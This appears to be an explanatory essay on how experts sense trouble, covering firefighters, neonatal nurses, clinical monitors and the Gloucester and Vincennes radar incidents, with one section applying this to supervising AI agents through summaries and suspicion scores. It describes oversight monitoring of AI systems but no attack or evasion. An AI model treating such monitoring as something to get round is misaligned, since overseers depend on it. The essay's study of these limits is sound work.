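# How experts notice that something is wrong, and what changes when automation stands between them and the evidence

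## Expert intuition and perception through machines: the background

Experienced people in dangerous jobs sometimes sense trouble before they can say what it is. Psychologists have studied this ability since the 1980s, first in firefighters and later in nurses and military officers, largely by asking them to go back over their hardest cases. The firefighters and nurses in the early studies could see, hear or touch what they were judging. In much skilled work, a machine now stands between the expert and the evidence. A plant operator may know a boiler only from a screen, and a person in charge of AI systems may know their work only from another AI system's summary. Whether the ability survives that change depends partly on how it works.

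### The fire officer

The standard example is a fire officer, usually described as a lieutenant, who ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor gave way. The research psychologist Gary Klein and his team collected the story for a US Army study of decisions under time pressure. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) gives his rank as captain. He had led his men into the first floor of a house where smoke, but no fire, was visible from the street. They found flames toward the rear, took them for the source, and turned the hose on them. The water did not have the effect it should have had, so they backed off and tried again. The room was getting very hot and, oddly, very quiet. The captain had no idea what was going on, but he told everyone to get out. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed within about a minute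 of his order.

He attributed the decision to a "sixth sense." In the interview he could name some of what had bothered him: the heat, which water failed to bring down, and the quiet. He habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open, so he could feel the heat and notice the quiet. Klein's team thought the cue was the mismatch among heat, noise and the effect of water, which had fit together in the house fires he knew.

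The story calls for some caution. The captain described the fire ten years after it happened, and the report's two tellings differ. In one, the whole crew is outside before the collapse; in the other, the captain is still indoors, asking about a man he believes is missing, and has to jump from a window. Later versions differ more. Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* describes a lieutenant in a two-story house. Another account in the same trade magazine puts him in a one-story house with a kitchen fire, and in it Klein recalls that the man believed he had ESP. In every version, water fails to put out the fire and the officer gets his people out. Nobody can now check whether the heat and quiet prompted his decision at the time, or whether he worked out that explanation after learning about the basement. The study also did not count the times an officer pulled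 a crew out on a bad feeling and the floor did not collapse.

### From recognition to action

The firefighter interviews helped start a field called naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people judge and decide in real work, under time pressure and uncertainty. The field took shape at a 1989 meeting of researchers in Dayton, Ohio. *Accomplishments of Naturalistic Decision Making Research and Applications to Emerging Defense Challenges* (Hoffman, 2015) recounts that they had been studying different professions and found they shared goals and methods. They were unhappy with laboratory research, which typically gave college students an artificial problem and a set of options. The meeting led to a book, *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), about experienced people who have to act while conditions keep changing and goals stay vague.

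Klein's team guessed that fire commanders, being short of time, would compare only two options instead of many. The commanders said they did not compare options at all, and some denied ever making decisions. One said he just followed procedures. In *Insight*, Klein (2011) recounts asking to see the manual and learning that nobody had written the procedures down.

The team interviewed 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, and identified 156 moments when an officer could have acted differently. In 127 of them, the officer recognized a familiar kind of situation and did what is usually done in it. Klein built the recognition-primed decision model from this finding.

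Recognition comes first. An officer pulls up at a house, sees smoke at the back and thinks: kitchen fire. He is not remembering one particular kitchen. Hundreds of fires have merged into a prototype, and along with the match come a sense of which cues matter, what ought to happen next, which goals are realistic and what the usual response is. (A cue, here and below, is any feature of a situation that carries meaning for someone who knows how to read it, and that includes something expected that does not occur.)

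The expectancies also help commanders notice when they have misread a fire. At a plastics factory, one commander aimed his hoses at what he took to be the source of the smoke. If he was right, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. A novice without that expectation would have had no reason to be surprised when it did not, but the commander concluded that the fire was burning further inside.

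Next the officer tests the response that came to mind by imagining it, a step Klein calls mental simulation. One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman lying face down across the supports of a highway sign. He imagined using the standard harness, which fastens from the front, and saw that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. Another standard strap had the same problem. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders, which buckles from behind. He imagined using it, found no problem and ordered it done, all in under a minute. He chose the first option he expected to work, without comparing options to find the best one.

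The simulation was wrong, because ladder belts fit burly people in heavy coats and the woman was slight. She slid out of the belt and fell into the arms of a second crew, who had raised a ladder from the road below.

ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) still teaches the model in much this form, with one loop for matching patterns and another for simulating actions, and states that later research on soldiers, athletes and pilots supports it. ShadowBox is Klein's company and sells training based on these ideas. In 1988, Klein's team was more cautious, offering the interviews as a source of hypotheses and saying that they were not firm evidence for the model.

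The study is also limited because it covers how experts choose what to do in much more detail than how they come to feel that something is off. Only three of the 156 decision points depended on a failed match, including the captain's. Klein and several colleagues examined problem detection separately in a 2005 study. A violated expectancy also does not always alert a person to trouble. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) reviews 25 poor decisions and attributes most to inexperience and some to information that arrived too late. In a third group, the person had all the information but explained each clue away. Klein calls a person's current account of a situation a frame. The frame that lets an expert be surprised can also lead the expert to explain the surprise away.

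### The case for formulas

A different group of psychologists had spent decades collecting evidence that expert judgment is worse than experts think. This work goes back to 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as success at college, relapse and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every case.

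*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reviews the research that followed. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality tests. He then built a statistical model of each clinician, using only that clinician's past judgments. On new cases the models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, probably because a model, unlike a person, weighs the same facts the same way every time. A 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues covered 136 comparisons between formulas and human judges, mainly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the judges did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

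Meehl also gave the best-known example on the other side. Suppose an equation based on a professor's age, academic field and introversion gives a 90 percent chance that he will go to the movies tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the equation. It has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to include, but this one is enough to decide the prediction.

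Meehl did not mean the broken-leg example as a general license to overrule formulas. A broken leg is easy to verify, and its effect on an evening out is clear. Most exceptions that clinicians think they see are much less certain, and Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. Someone using a formula therefore has to be able to learn about a broken leg, but also has to follow the formula in the many cases where there is no such exception.

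### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Daniel Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After an interview, he would feel sure that he knew how the candidate would turn out. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but his feeling of certainty stayed just as strong. He went on to study errors of judgment for most of his career, which made him and Klein natural opponents. They spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed.

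They concluded that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. First, the person must be working in what they call a high-validity environment, one regular enough that the cues a person can observe are reliably related to what happens next. Second, the person must have learned those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings and sick infants meet the first condition fairly well, but the future price of a single stock and the state of world politics in fifteen years do not. Poker meets it despite the role of chance, since good players find better bets over time even though they still lose hands.

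Experience alone does not make intuition reliable. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to spot which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. Experts also may not notice where their skill ends. The firefighter interviews include a fire at an oil pumping station, where veteran chiefs from six small towns faced flames over 50 feet high and had no prototype for such a fire. They floundered for two days, then stopped for a third to plan. "Our heads were like stone," one of them said. The fire burned for a week, and they got it under control largely by bringing in consultants who had seen such fires before.

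Confidence is no guide to whether a hunch comes from skill or luck. People are good at detecting broken patterns in the world but often can't tell where their own hunches come from, so a lucky guess and a trained perception can feel the same. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of the feeling of confidence to how consistent a person's information is, which means that thin but repetitive evidence can leave people far too sure.

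Klein and Kahneman never agreed on how much weight to give intuition. In a later interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein advised treating a gut feeling as a data point and deliberately testing it, while Kahneman advised delaying intuition until as much information as possible has been gathered. Klein's advice seems better suited to noticing trouble. An uneasy nurse who orders a blood test loses little if the unease was groundless, so a hunch that only prompts a check can be useful even if it is often wrong. It would still need to be right sometimes, so the two conditions still matter.

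The two men also agreed that people must keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgment, in case it fails or conditions change. They added that this is hard because people grow passive when a machine is in charge, which researchers study as automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem.

### Layers between a person and an event

Mediated perception means knowing a situation through a sensor, display, score or summary instead of observing it directly. These come in layers, which the captain's fire can illustrate if we suppose he was in a van outside the house, relying on instruments instead of his ears.

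The *event* is everything going on in the room, including the quiet. A *sensor* records only what somebody chose to measure, at the spot where they put it. A thermometer on the wall measures the heat at the wall but not at the floor, and if nobody installed a microphone, the quiet isn't recorded. No later layer can recover the lost detail.

A *display* shows the reading to a person, often as only the current value, without the trend. For a fire crew, 300 degrees is good news if the temperature is falling and very bad news if it is rising.

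A *score* combines several readings into one figure, such as a danger level from 0 to 100, and this can easily lose their timing. The captain's clue depended partly on sequence, since the heat did not drop *after* the water went on. An average over the past five minutes would still reflect the heat, but not the order of events.

The *written summary* comes last. It might read, "Crew has entered, has found fire at the rear, is applying water." This could all be true, but summaries mostly record what happened, and a writer mentions that something didn't happen only if they had expected it to. Two of the captain's clues were absences of this kind, the lack of cooling and the missing noise.

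The layers correspond only loosely to the losses. A slow sensor can lose a trend, and a careful writer can mention that something was absent. Machines can also add information or consistency. A thermal camera pointed at the floor might have worked better than the captain's hearing, and a score has the consistency that Goldberg's clinicians lacked. A person's account can also be a layer between an expert and the evidence. At the plastics factory, men on the roof reported that it felt spongy, which is a sign of fire underneath. Every roof feels spongy to inexperienced firefighters, so their description alone was weak evidence, and the commander went up to feel the roof for himself. The report on that fire also describes a captain who thought his warning from the roof had not been taken seriously and climbed down to repeat it face to face.

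Kahneman and Klein's point about confidence applies fairly strongly to the top layer, the summary. A summary is written to be coherent, and that coherence alone may make a reader feel well informed.

### Supervising AI through the upper layers

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for people to check directly, usually with help from other AI. The supervised systems are often agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs, searching files and so on. Each run leaves a transcript, a full log of what the agent did, what its tools returned and what reasoning it wrote out. This log is the raw record, the least processed evidence a supervisor can get. A person can't carefully read ten thousand transcripts, so developers assign other AI agents (called analysis agents below) to read them, or have a model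 summarize each transcript and then summarize the summaries, which is known as hierarchical summarization. Some methods score every transcript for suspicious behavior and pass only the highest-scoring ones to a person.

All of these put the supervisor in the van. Someone has to decide beforehand what the analysis agents should look for and what the score should count, and will naturally think of failures people already know about. The fire captain noticed the quiet without being asked to listen for it. Can a supervisor who sees only the upper layers still notice something that nobody told the system to report?

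## Neonatal nurses who recognize infection early

Neonatal nurses can see and touch the babies in their care, and they also rely on charts, monitors and test results. Some have called for help before a blood test showed any infection, and since the late 1980s researchers have tried to find out how they recognized it.

### Two nurses and one baby

The best-known case comes from interviews with 19 neonatal nurses by Beth Crandall, a colleague of Klein's, and her co-workers. An experienced nurse was supervising a trainee who had almost finished her orientation and was doing most of the care herself. Near the end of a shift, the instructor walked past an incubator and the baby inside caught her eye. His color was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. She looked at the chart, which showed an unstable temperature. His heel was still bleeding several minutes after being pricked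 for a blood sample. She asked the trainee how he was doing, and the trainee said he seemed kind of sleepy.

The instructor went straight to the doctor and told him they were "in big trouble" with this baby. The doctor started antibiotics and ordered cultures. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

The trainee had nearly all the same information. The baby's temperature had dropped at each of four readings, and she had noticed it dropping, thought he was getting cold, and turned up the heat in the incubator. The instructor saw the same readings together with the skin, the belly and the bleeding, and thought he was getting sick.

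Warming a cold baby is sensible, but it can hide evidence of infection, because a warmer incubator also raises a sick baby's temperature. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Suspected Sepsis Clinical Pathway*, a protocol for staff, now covers almost exactly this mistake. It lists a change in how much incubator support a baby needs as a possible sign of infection. Under the protocol, staff who attribute a temperature change to the room or the incubator should keep looking for other signs. It also lists mottling, lethargy, a swollen abdomen and new bleeding, so a trainee today could find everything the instructor noticed written down.

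### Getting nurses to describe what they saw

Like many experts, the nurses could not at first explain how they knew, so much of this knowledge was hard to draw out. According to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (2019), a review of interview methods in medicine, experts who teach a procedure typically leave out about 70 percent of the decisions it requires.

Crandall's team used the critical decision method, an interview technique that Klein's group had developed with firefighters and others. The interviewer asks the expert for one difficult case, and they go over it several times. The expert first gives a short account of what happened, and then they build a timeline together. Next they stop at each point where the expert made a decision or came to see the situation differently, and the interviewer asks what the expert could see, hear or otherwise know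 at that moment. Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as what the expert would have done if one of the signs had been missing. Interviewers mostly avoid asking why someone made a judgment, since people are unreliable about their own reasons.

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published the results in 1993. Thirty-six percent of the cues nurses had used to recognize early sepsis correctly did not appear in the medical literature or in training materials. These included poor muscle tone, swelling and what the nurses called "sick eyes." Kahneman and Klein add that a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who had moved from an adult ward might have drawn the wrong conclusion from them. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital, and the researchers turned them into a course for new neonatal nurses.

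This is probably the most useful finding from the interviews, but the 36 percent describes only what nurses said they had noticed in babies who turned out to be infected. To know whether "sick eyes" predict sepsis, someone would also have to count the babies with sick eyes who were fine.

Writing the signs down has not solved the problem either, since someone still has to see a sleepy baby with a falling temperature and recall that these signs can mean sepsis. *Unrecognized Neonatal Sepsis* (2025), a safety alert from the Children's Hospital Association, warns that the symptoms vary a great deal and are often nonspecific. It reports that failures to recognize sepsis led to organ failure and death in recent cases.

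### How people come to suspect a problem

Crandall's interviews later became part of a much larger collection. For their 2005 study, Klein, Pliske, Crandall and Woods reviewed more than 1,000 incidents that nurses, firefighters, weather forecasters, naval officers and others had described in earlier projects. They added eight new interviews, five with wildland firefighters who had recently had to retreat to safety and three with surgeons who remove gallbladders through small incisions. They were studying problem detection, the moment when someone first becomes concerned that events are going wrong, before any diagnosis.

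The most complete existing account was Cowan's 1986 model, published in a management journal. In this model, small discrepancies build up between how things are and how people want them to be. People pay attention only once the discrepancies together pass a threshold. They then decide whether the situation is a problem and, if so, look for more information to work out what kind. Cowan had not based the model on records of real incidents.

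Klein's team thought the instructor's account ruled out Cowan's view, under which she would have added up the skin, the belly, the temperature, the bleeding and the sleepiness until the total was high enough to worry her. She was concerned at first glance, and that concern made her open the chart and question the trainee. She noticed most of the discrepancies only because she was already worried.

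Klein's team proposed a different explanation, based on what they call the data/frame model. People build a frame, their current account of a situation, from the facts they have, and the frame determines which other facts they look for and how they interpret them. They can fill in the frame, question it, defend it by explaining away whatever does not fit, compare it with another, or replace it. In this model, problem detection begins when someone questions the frame.

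Sometimes the evidence against a frame is obvious. In one naval exercise, a cruiser's commander was expecting a raid of about 40 aircraft and took the first six for its leading group. When more than 30 others came in from a different direction, nobody needed expertise to see that the first six had been a decoy. Cases like the baby's are harder because the sign means little to anyone who doesn't already half suspect what it means. The trainee could probably have told mottled skin from normal skin if someone had asked her to, but she didn't know how a baby looks at the start of sepsis, which would have made the difference seem important. Klein's team suggest that in such cases noticing the sign and rethinking the situation may be a single act. On this account, the instructor saw that the baby might be in trouble as she noticed the mottled skin, without having to work out afterward what it implied.

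They also expected small discrepancies to have almost the opposite effect from the one in Cowan's model. Someone who has let several pass has probably explained each one away, becoming more committed to the frame each time. That person would hold on to the frame, perhaps more and more firmly, and then give it up all at once rather than doubt it steadily more. The 2005 study predicts this but does not test it.

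### Expertise, stance and attention

According to Klein's team, whether someone picks up a subtle sign depends mainly on expertise, stance and attention.

Besides a trained eye, experts have expectations that help them notice when something fails to happen, as the fire commanders did. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American naval commander received a report that Iraqi forces had fired a missile in his general direction. He prepared his crew to defend the ship, but noticed that no other ship in the area was sending messages about a missile, though all of them should have detected one. He decided the report was probably wrong, so he kept up his defenses but turned most of his attention to other things, and it turned out that there was no missile.

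Stance is a person's readiness to find trouble, from complacent to actively searching. Skilled weather forecasters come to work looking for what they call the problem of the day, the unsettled part of the weather that will need watching. Less skilled ones more often just try to make the best forecast they can. In about half of the neonatal cases, the nurse was already on the alert when she noticed the first signs. The instructor had seen enough babies deteriorate to be looking for the next one, whereas the trainee was monitoring and recording, which was her job. People can also be too suspicious, and the range that Klein's team describe ends in a kind of hysteria, where people overreact to every passing fluctuation.

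Attention includes deciding which instruments to consult and how much to trust them. A temperature probe that stops at 150 degrees can't show that a tank has reached 500. Surgeons working through small incisions told the interviewers that they missed the feel they had in open surgery. Klein's team also point out that a colleague or an automatic system may detect the early signs and not report them. A problem that developed slowly then looks like a sudden emergency to everyone else.

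The surgeons and firefighters had ways to compensate for some of this. One surgeon said the team would switch to open surgery if they had not positively identified a particular duct within another five minutes. A firefighter described setting an imaginary egg timer when things moved more slowly than expected, and withdrawing if conditions kept getting worse. Both had decided in advance what would count as trouble, which made it harder to explain away later.

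### A nurse who did not believe the test

In another case, a nurse received a large newborn who had spent almost two hours with her mother, about an hour longer than usual. The baby was pale and sweating a little, and her hand or foot shook when she cried or moved. She looked to the nurse as if she had low blood sugar, which is more common in large babies. But a test strip put her blood sugar between 45 and 90, and only a result below 45 counted as critical.

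The nurse repeated the test several times and kept getting results she did not believe. She wondered whether the strips were faulty, whether she had left the blood on long enough, and whether she had rinsed it off with hot water instead of cold. Eventually someone from the laboratory came to the unit on other business, and the nurse asked for a proper blood test, which gave a result of 25.

She had reason to doubt the strip only because she could look at the baby as well. She also knew how the test worked and could think of specific ways it could go wrong.

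This case is also an example of explaining away. The nurse had a frame, received several results that contradicted it, and found reasons to dismiss them all. Klein's team describe it in those terms. If the laboratory had reported a blood sugar of 70, the nurse would have looked stubborn for doing the same thing.

Experts may be more prone to that kind of error than beginners, because they know more possible explanations for an awkward fact. Studies of process-control emergencies that Klein's team cite describe operators who formed an account that was right, or at least plausible, at the start and then kept it as the evidence changed. The person who saw the problem had often just arrived and had no earlier account to defend. Other researchers have seen pediatric cardiologists do much the same as the operators in cases designed to mislead them. The nurse differed mainly in that she then got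 a better test, which could have proved her wrong, from someone who did not share her suspicion. She was also lucky that someone from the laboratory came by.

A nurse who suspects a problem also has to persuade other people. Another nurse noticed fine tremors on one side of a very premature baby and thought he was having seizures. The doctors disagreed. The next night the tremors were stronger and more frequent, and his oxygen level fell with each one. He was also thrusting his tongue slightly, which looked like sucking, but babies born that early do not normally suck. On the third night she convinced a doctor to order tests, which showed a severe brain hemorrhage. The baby recovered and went home. Cowan's model fits the doctors better than the nurse, because she was worried on the first night, while they needed the evidence to accumulate.

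### What the interviews cannot show

Klein's team acknowledged the limits of their method. As with the firefighters, they used the interviews to generate hypotheses, and they did not code the incidents or count how often each pattern occurred.

Their case against Cowan is also weaker than it looks. They chose incidents for their subtle signs, and such incidents are the least likely to fit a model in which evidence accumulates until nobody can overlook it. They state that none of their cases fit that model, just after accepting that one strategy they found, in which several different anomalies alert someone to a problem, is consistent with it. In Cowan's model, as Gregg (2015) describes it in *Nurses' Problem Detection of Infection Risk*, people also compare what they observe with what they expect, so the two accounts may be closer than Klein's team suggest.

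The biggest gap, as in the firefighter study, is that nobody counted the false alarms. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, partly addressed this. She interviewed 19 nurses at three hospitals about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40 percent of the babies who develop it. She asked each nurse for a correct suspicion, a hunch that proved wrong, and a case the nurse had missed or mistaken for something else. She divided the incidents into 117 stages and coded what the nurse noticed, how worried she was and what she did. A second person coded a sample, and the two agreed well on signs and levels of worry, but less well on actions.

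The nurses' strategy had elements of both theories. A single early sign, such as a swelling belly, made them watch more closely and look for particular further signs. Two or more early bowel signs combined with signs of infection usually made them call a doctor or the nurse in charge. That is fairly close to a threshold, although the nurses also had to know which signs belonged together, because almost any sign could be explained away on its own.

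Militello was surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the 5 less experienced ones. The less experienced nurses all had at least two years in nursing, which may be long enough to learn the strategy. She did not publish how often the nurses' hunches were wrong, and she could not have worked it out by asking each nurse for one example.

In an experiment, Gregg showed 24 neonatal nurses a series of written cases on a laptop, one fact at a time, and asked after each fact whether the baby was at risk of infection. Some cases contained one or three risk factors among neutral facts, and others contained none. The nurses were either experienced, with at least ten years on the unit, or novices, with less than two.

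Overall, experience made no significant difference to how readily the nurses flagged a baby, whether or not the case included risk factors. Experience did help them identify the problem. By the end of a case, experienced nurses named the right type of infection 56 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for novices. Without time pressure, one risk factor raised suspicion about as much as three did, which fits poorly with Cowan's account. Nurses who had to hurry did benefit from the additional risk factors.

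The cases consisted of written facts, such as how many days a catheter had been in place. Somebody had already decided which facts mattered and put them into words, which is a large part of what the instructor did for herself at the incubator. This may be why experience made so little difference. If so, even an accurate written summary takes away some of an expert's advantage. However, with only 24 nurses, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience, and judging risk factors is a different task from spotting an infection that has already begun.

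### How often worry turns out to be right

To measure intuition fairly, researchers have to record it before anyone knows the outcome. Van den Bruel and colleagues did this in *Clinicians' Gut Feeling About Serious Infections in Children* (2012), a study in which family doctors and other clinicians in Belgium recorded whether they felt that something was wrong in spite of their own assessment. Of the 3,369 children whom the clinicians examined and judged not to be seriously ill, six later went to the hospital with a serious infection.

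They had that feeling about 46 of the children, including two of the six. It was therefore wrong more than 95 percent of the time, and it missed four of the six cases. It was still informative, because the rate of serious infection among those 46 children was roughly 25 times the overall rate of about 1 in 560. With so few cases, the true figure could be much lower or higher. But if the response to a bad feeling is a second look or a phone call the next morning, it seems worth checking 44 children unnecessarily to find two who are seriously ill.

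Nurses' worry has also helped predict deterioration on adult wards. Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues (2016), in *Nurses' 'Worry' as Predictor of Deteriorating Surgical Ward Patients*, followed 3,522 surgical patients in the Netherlands, 102 of whom died unexpectedly or needed an unplanned move to more intensive care. Nurses recorded whether they were worried and noted signs such as agitation or a change in breathing. The researchers measured how well these records distinguished the 102 from the other patients, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The nurses' indicators scored about 0.85, and a standard score based on vital signs scored about 0.86. Combined, they scored about 0.91, so the nurses were picking up something that the vital signs did not contain.

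Part of this result may be circular. A doctor may transfer a patient to intensive care partly because the nurse is worried, and that transfer then counts as a correct prediction. Few of the patients died unexpectedly, so most of the result depends on these transfers.

None of these figures come from neonatal intensive care, and none test the claim that the best nurses recognize infection before laboratory tests detect it. They do make it likely that clinicians' unease is informative, as Kahneman and Klein would expect of people who see many patients and soon learn what happened to them.

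### Warnings from heartbeats and nursing charts

Infection also causes changes that no nurse can see. Before some premature babies look ill, their heart rate begins to vary less than it should and slows briefly from time to time. These changes are spread over thousands of heartbeats. An ordinary bedside monitor picks up every beat but displays the current rate, which can look normal throughout. The HeRO monitor analyzes the same signal and gives staff a number for how much the baby's risk of sepsis in the next day has risen.

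Moorman, Carlo and colleagues tested the monitor in *Mortality Reduction by Heart Rate Characteristic Monitoring in Very Low Birth Weight Neonates* (2011), a randomized trial of 3,003 very small babies in nine intensive care units. The monitor calculated a score for every baby, but staff could see it for only half of them. In that half, 8.1 percent died, compared with 10.2 percent of the others, or about one fewer death for every 48 babies. The evidence is good but not overwhelming, because chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4 percent of the time, and the trial's main measure, days alive and off a ventilator, did not improve significantly.

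The researchers did not tell staff what to do when the score went up. It can rise for reasons other than infection, so someone still had to examine the baby. The score may have worked partly by giving nurses a reason to look again at a baby they would otherwise have walked past, but the trial was not designed to test this. The display added a layer between staff and the heartbeat. This layer helped because it kept a pattern that the older display had left out, and because the nurses could still see the baby.

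CONCERN, a warning system for adult wards, uses records of how nurses monitor and chart their patients. When nurses are uneasy about a patient, they tend to check vital signs more often than the schedule requires, write more comments and chart at unusual hours. They may do this well before they would be ready to call a doctor. The software learns which of these patterns tend to come before a patient gets worse and shows the care team a green, yellow or red rating.

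Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Surveillance System for Patient Deterioration*, reported a year-long trial covering 60,893 hospital stays in 74 units, half of which used CONCERN. Patients in the units with CONCERN had a 36 percent lower risk of dying at any given time in the hospital and a 7.5 percent lower risk of sepsis, and their stays were about a tenth shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25 percent, which could mean that staff were acting sooner, though it also means more work for intensive care. The drop in deaths is surprisingly large for a system that gives staff a colored rating. Because the researchers randomized whole units and the staff knew which ones had the system, other differences between units may account for some of the drop.

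CONCERN doesn't require nurses to explain their unease, so a doctor can learn that a nurse is worried before the nurse can say why. But its rating is based on the nurses' charting, not on direct observation of the patient. If nurses came to trust a green rating and stopped making the extra checks, there would be fewer signs of worry in the charts, and the rating would stay green.

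## Naval officers judging radar contacts: HMS Gloucester and USS Vincennes

A nurse who doubts a reading can look at the baby, but an officer in charge of a warship's air defense usually has only instruments, because an aircraft or missile close enough to see may be too close to stop. A 1991 case aboard HMS Gloucester suggests that such officers can still develop an expert's sense that something is wrong. In a 1988 case aboard USS Vincennes, a trained crew made a serious mistake even though the ship's own data was accurate.

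### A contact off the Kuwaiti coast

In February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was helping protect the American battleship USS Missouri, which was shelling Iraqi positions in Kuwait. American A-6 attack aircraft flew home over the ships, often without the transponder signal that would have identified them. Michael Riley, the officer responsible for Gloucester's air defense, was used to seeing them on radar.

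Early on 25 February, a contact appeared off the coast, heading toward the ships. It looked about as large as an A-6 and moved about as fast, but Riley believed almost immediately that it was a missile. According to Klein, the radar Riley was watching could not measure height. A second radar could, but the crew had trouble directing it at the contact, and Riley learned only shortly before he fired that the contact was flying low. In an Associated Press report from the time, quoted by the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, a Royal Navy commander said that Gloucester launched two missiles at about 5 a.m., less than 50 seconds after detecting the contact. One of them destroyed the contact, an Iraqi Silkworm anti-ship missile, which came down about 700 yards from the Missouri.

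Riley thought he had seen the contact accelerate as it left the coast, which the A-6s did not do. The recordings showed no acceleration, and officers who reviewed them could not work out how he had distinguished the contact from an A-6.

Klein later offered an explanation based on where contacts first appeared on radar. Echoes from the land hid anything flying over or near the coast. An A-6 flew high enough to emerge from this clutter soon after crossing the shoreline. The missile flew lower, stayed hidden for longer and first appeared farther out to sea. It would seem to have covered the extra distance very quickly to someone used to seeing contacts appear close to the shore. Riley could have noticed a real difference in where the contact appeared and mistaken it for acceleration.

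He may also have been lucky. A contact coming from an enemy coast toward a battleship was a fairly good candidate for a missile anyway, and if it had been an A-6, people would now tell the story as a warning against intuition. But he had watched many A-6s without firing at them, and he fired at this contact before anyone knew what it was, so hindsight can't have produced his decision. It could have made him remember being sure sooner than he was. The explanation about the coast is also a reconstruction. It fits the geometry and accounts for his mistake about speed, but to test it, officers would have to watch recordings of both kinds of contact without knowing which was which.

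*Royal Navy*, a history of the ship by the print seller Hampshire Prints, gives some of the credit to Gloucester's work in the same waters since 1987. But crews change, and the experience that mattered was probably Riley's own with returning aircraft. He had seen enough of them to know where they normally appeared, so he could notice an exception without ever having seen a Silkworm on his screen.

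If so, the radar had to show where each contact first appeared relative to the coast. A table of size, course and speed would have left this out, and the missile and the aircraft looked alike on those three features.

### Seven minutes on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the event almost second by second, mainly from data tapes recorded by Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation.

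The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport and military base, at 10:17 a.m. local time, 27 minutes late. Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. The ship's radar picked up the airliner at 47 nautical miles, and about three minutes later the crew identified it as an F-14 fighter. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He had intended to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft did not turn away, but he waited until it was about 11 miles off. The missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The airliner had been climbing since takeoff, inside its assigned air corridor, and sending a civilian transponder code throughout.

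The F-14 label may have begun with a signal from a different aircraft. A ship can send a radio query to an aircraft's transponder, which replies with a code. The identification operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but the area from which his equipment accepted replies stayed near the airport. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals farther than normal. The investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground could have replied with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but nobody could verify the source.

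The operator announced a possible F-14, and someone added the label "F-14" to the contact on the large display in front of the captain. The label did not show that it was based on a brief reply, or where that reply had come from. The ship's main system never connected a military code with the airliner.

### How the crew came to believe it was diving

The captain and his senior officers faced four screens, each 42 inches square, which showed the area as a flat map. The screens could show a contact's position, course and speed, but not its current altitude. To get the altitude, an officer had to select the contact and read a number from a small text display on his own console. That display also listed range, speed, bearing and other figures, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, he had to find the altitude among them and compare it with an earlier reading.

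The captain received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. After that, the petty officer who coordinated tactical information began reporting that it was descending. The system recorded it climbing, from about 11,000 feet at 15 miles to 12,950 feet at 10 miles. One operator later remembered an altitude of 7,700 feet at 15 miles, and another remembered 7,800 feet at 10 miles. A third recalled hearing about a drop of 5,000 or 6,000 feet, although his console did not show altitude.

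Fogarty's team could not fully explain this. They suggested that the petty officer had confused range with altitude, or that he had called out only the falling range and others had taken it for altitude. They also traced one man's memory of 7,800 feet to the half-minute after the missiles hit, when the wreckage was passing through that height. Some of the crew may therefore have remembered the aircraft diving partly because they had watched it fall.

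### The reused track number

Another possible source of confusion was the number that identified the contact. Vincennes first reported it to other ships as track 4474. About a minute later, the frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. Vincennes's system matched the two reports, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474, which was the correct procedure. The British ship HMS Manchester then joined the data network and used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles to the southeast.

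Anyone on Vincennes who typed in the old number from memory could now have been reading about a different aircraft. *The Vicennes* [sic] *incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines how much the number change might have contributed to the incident.

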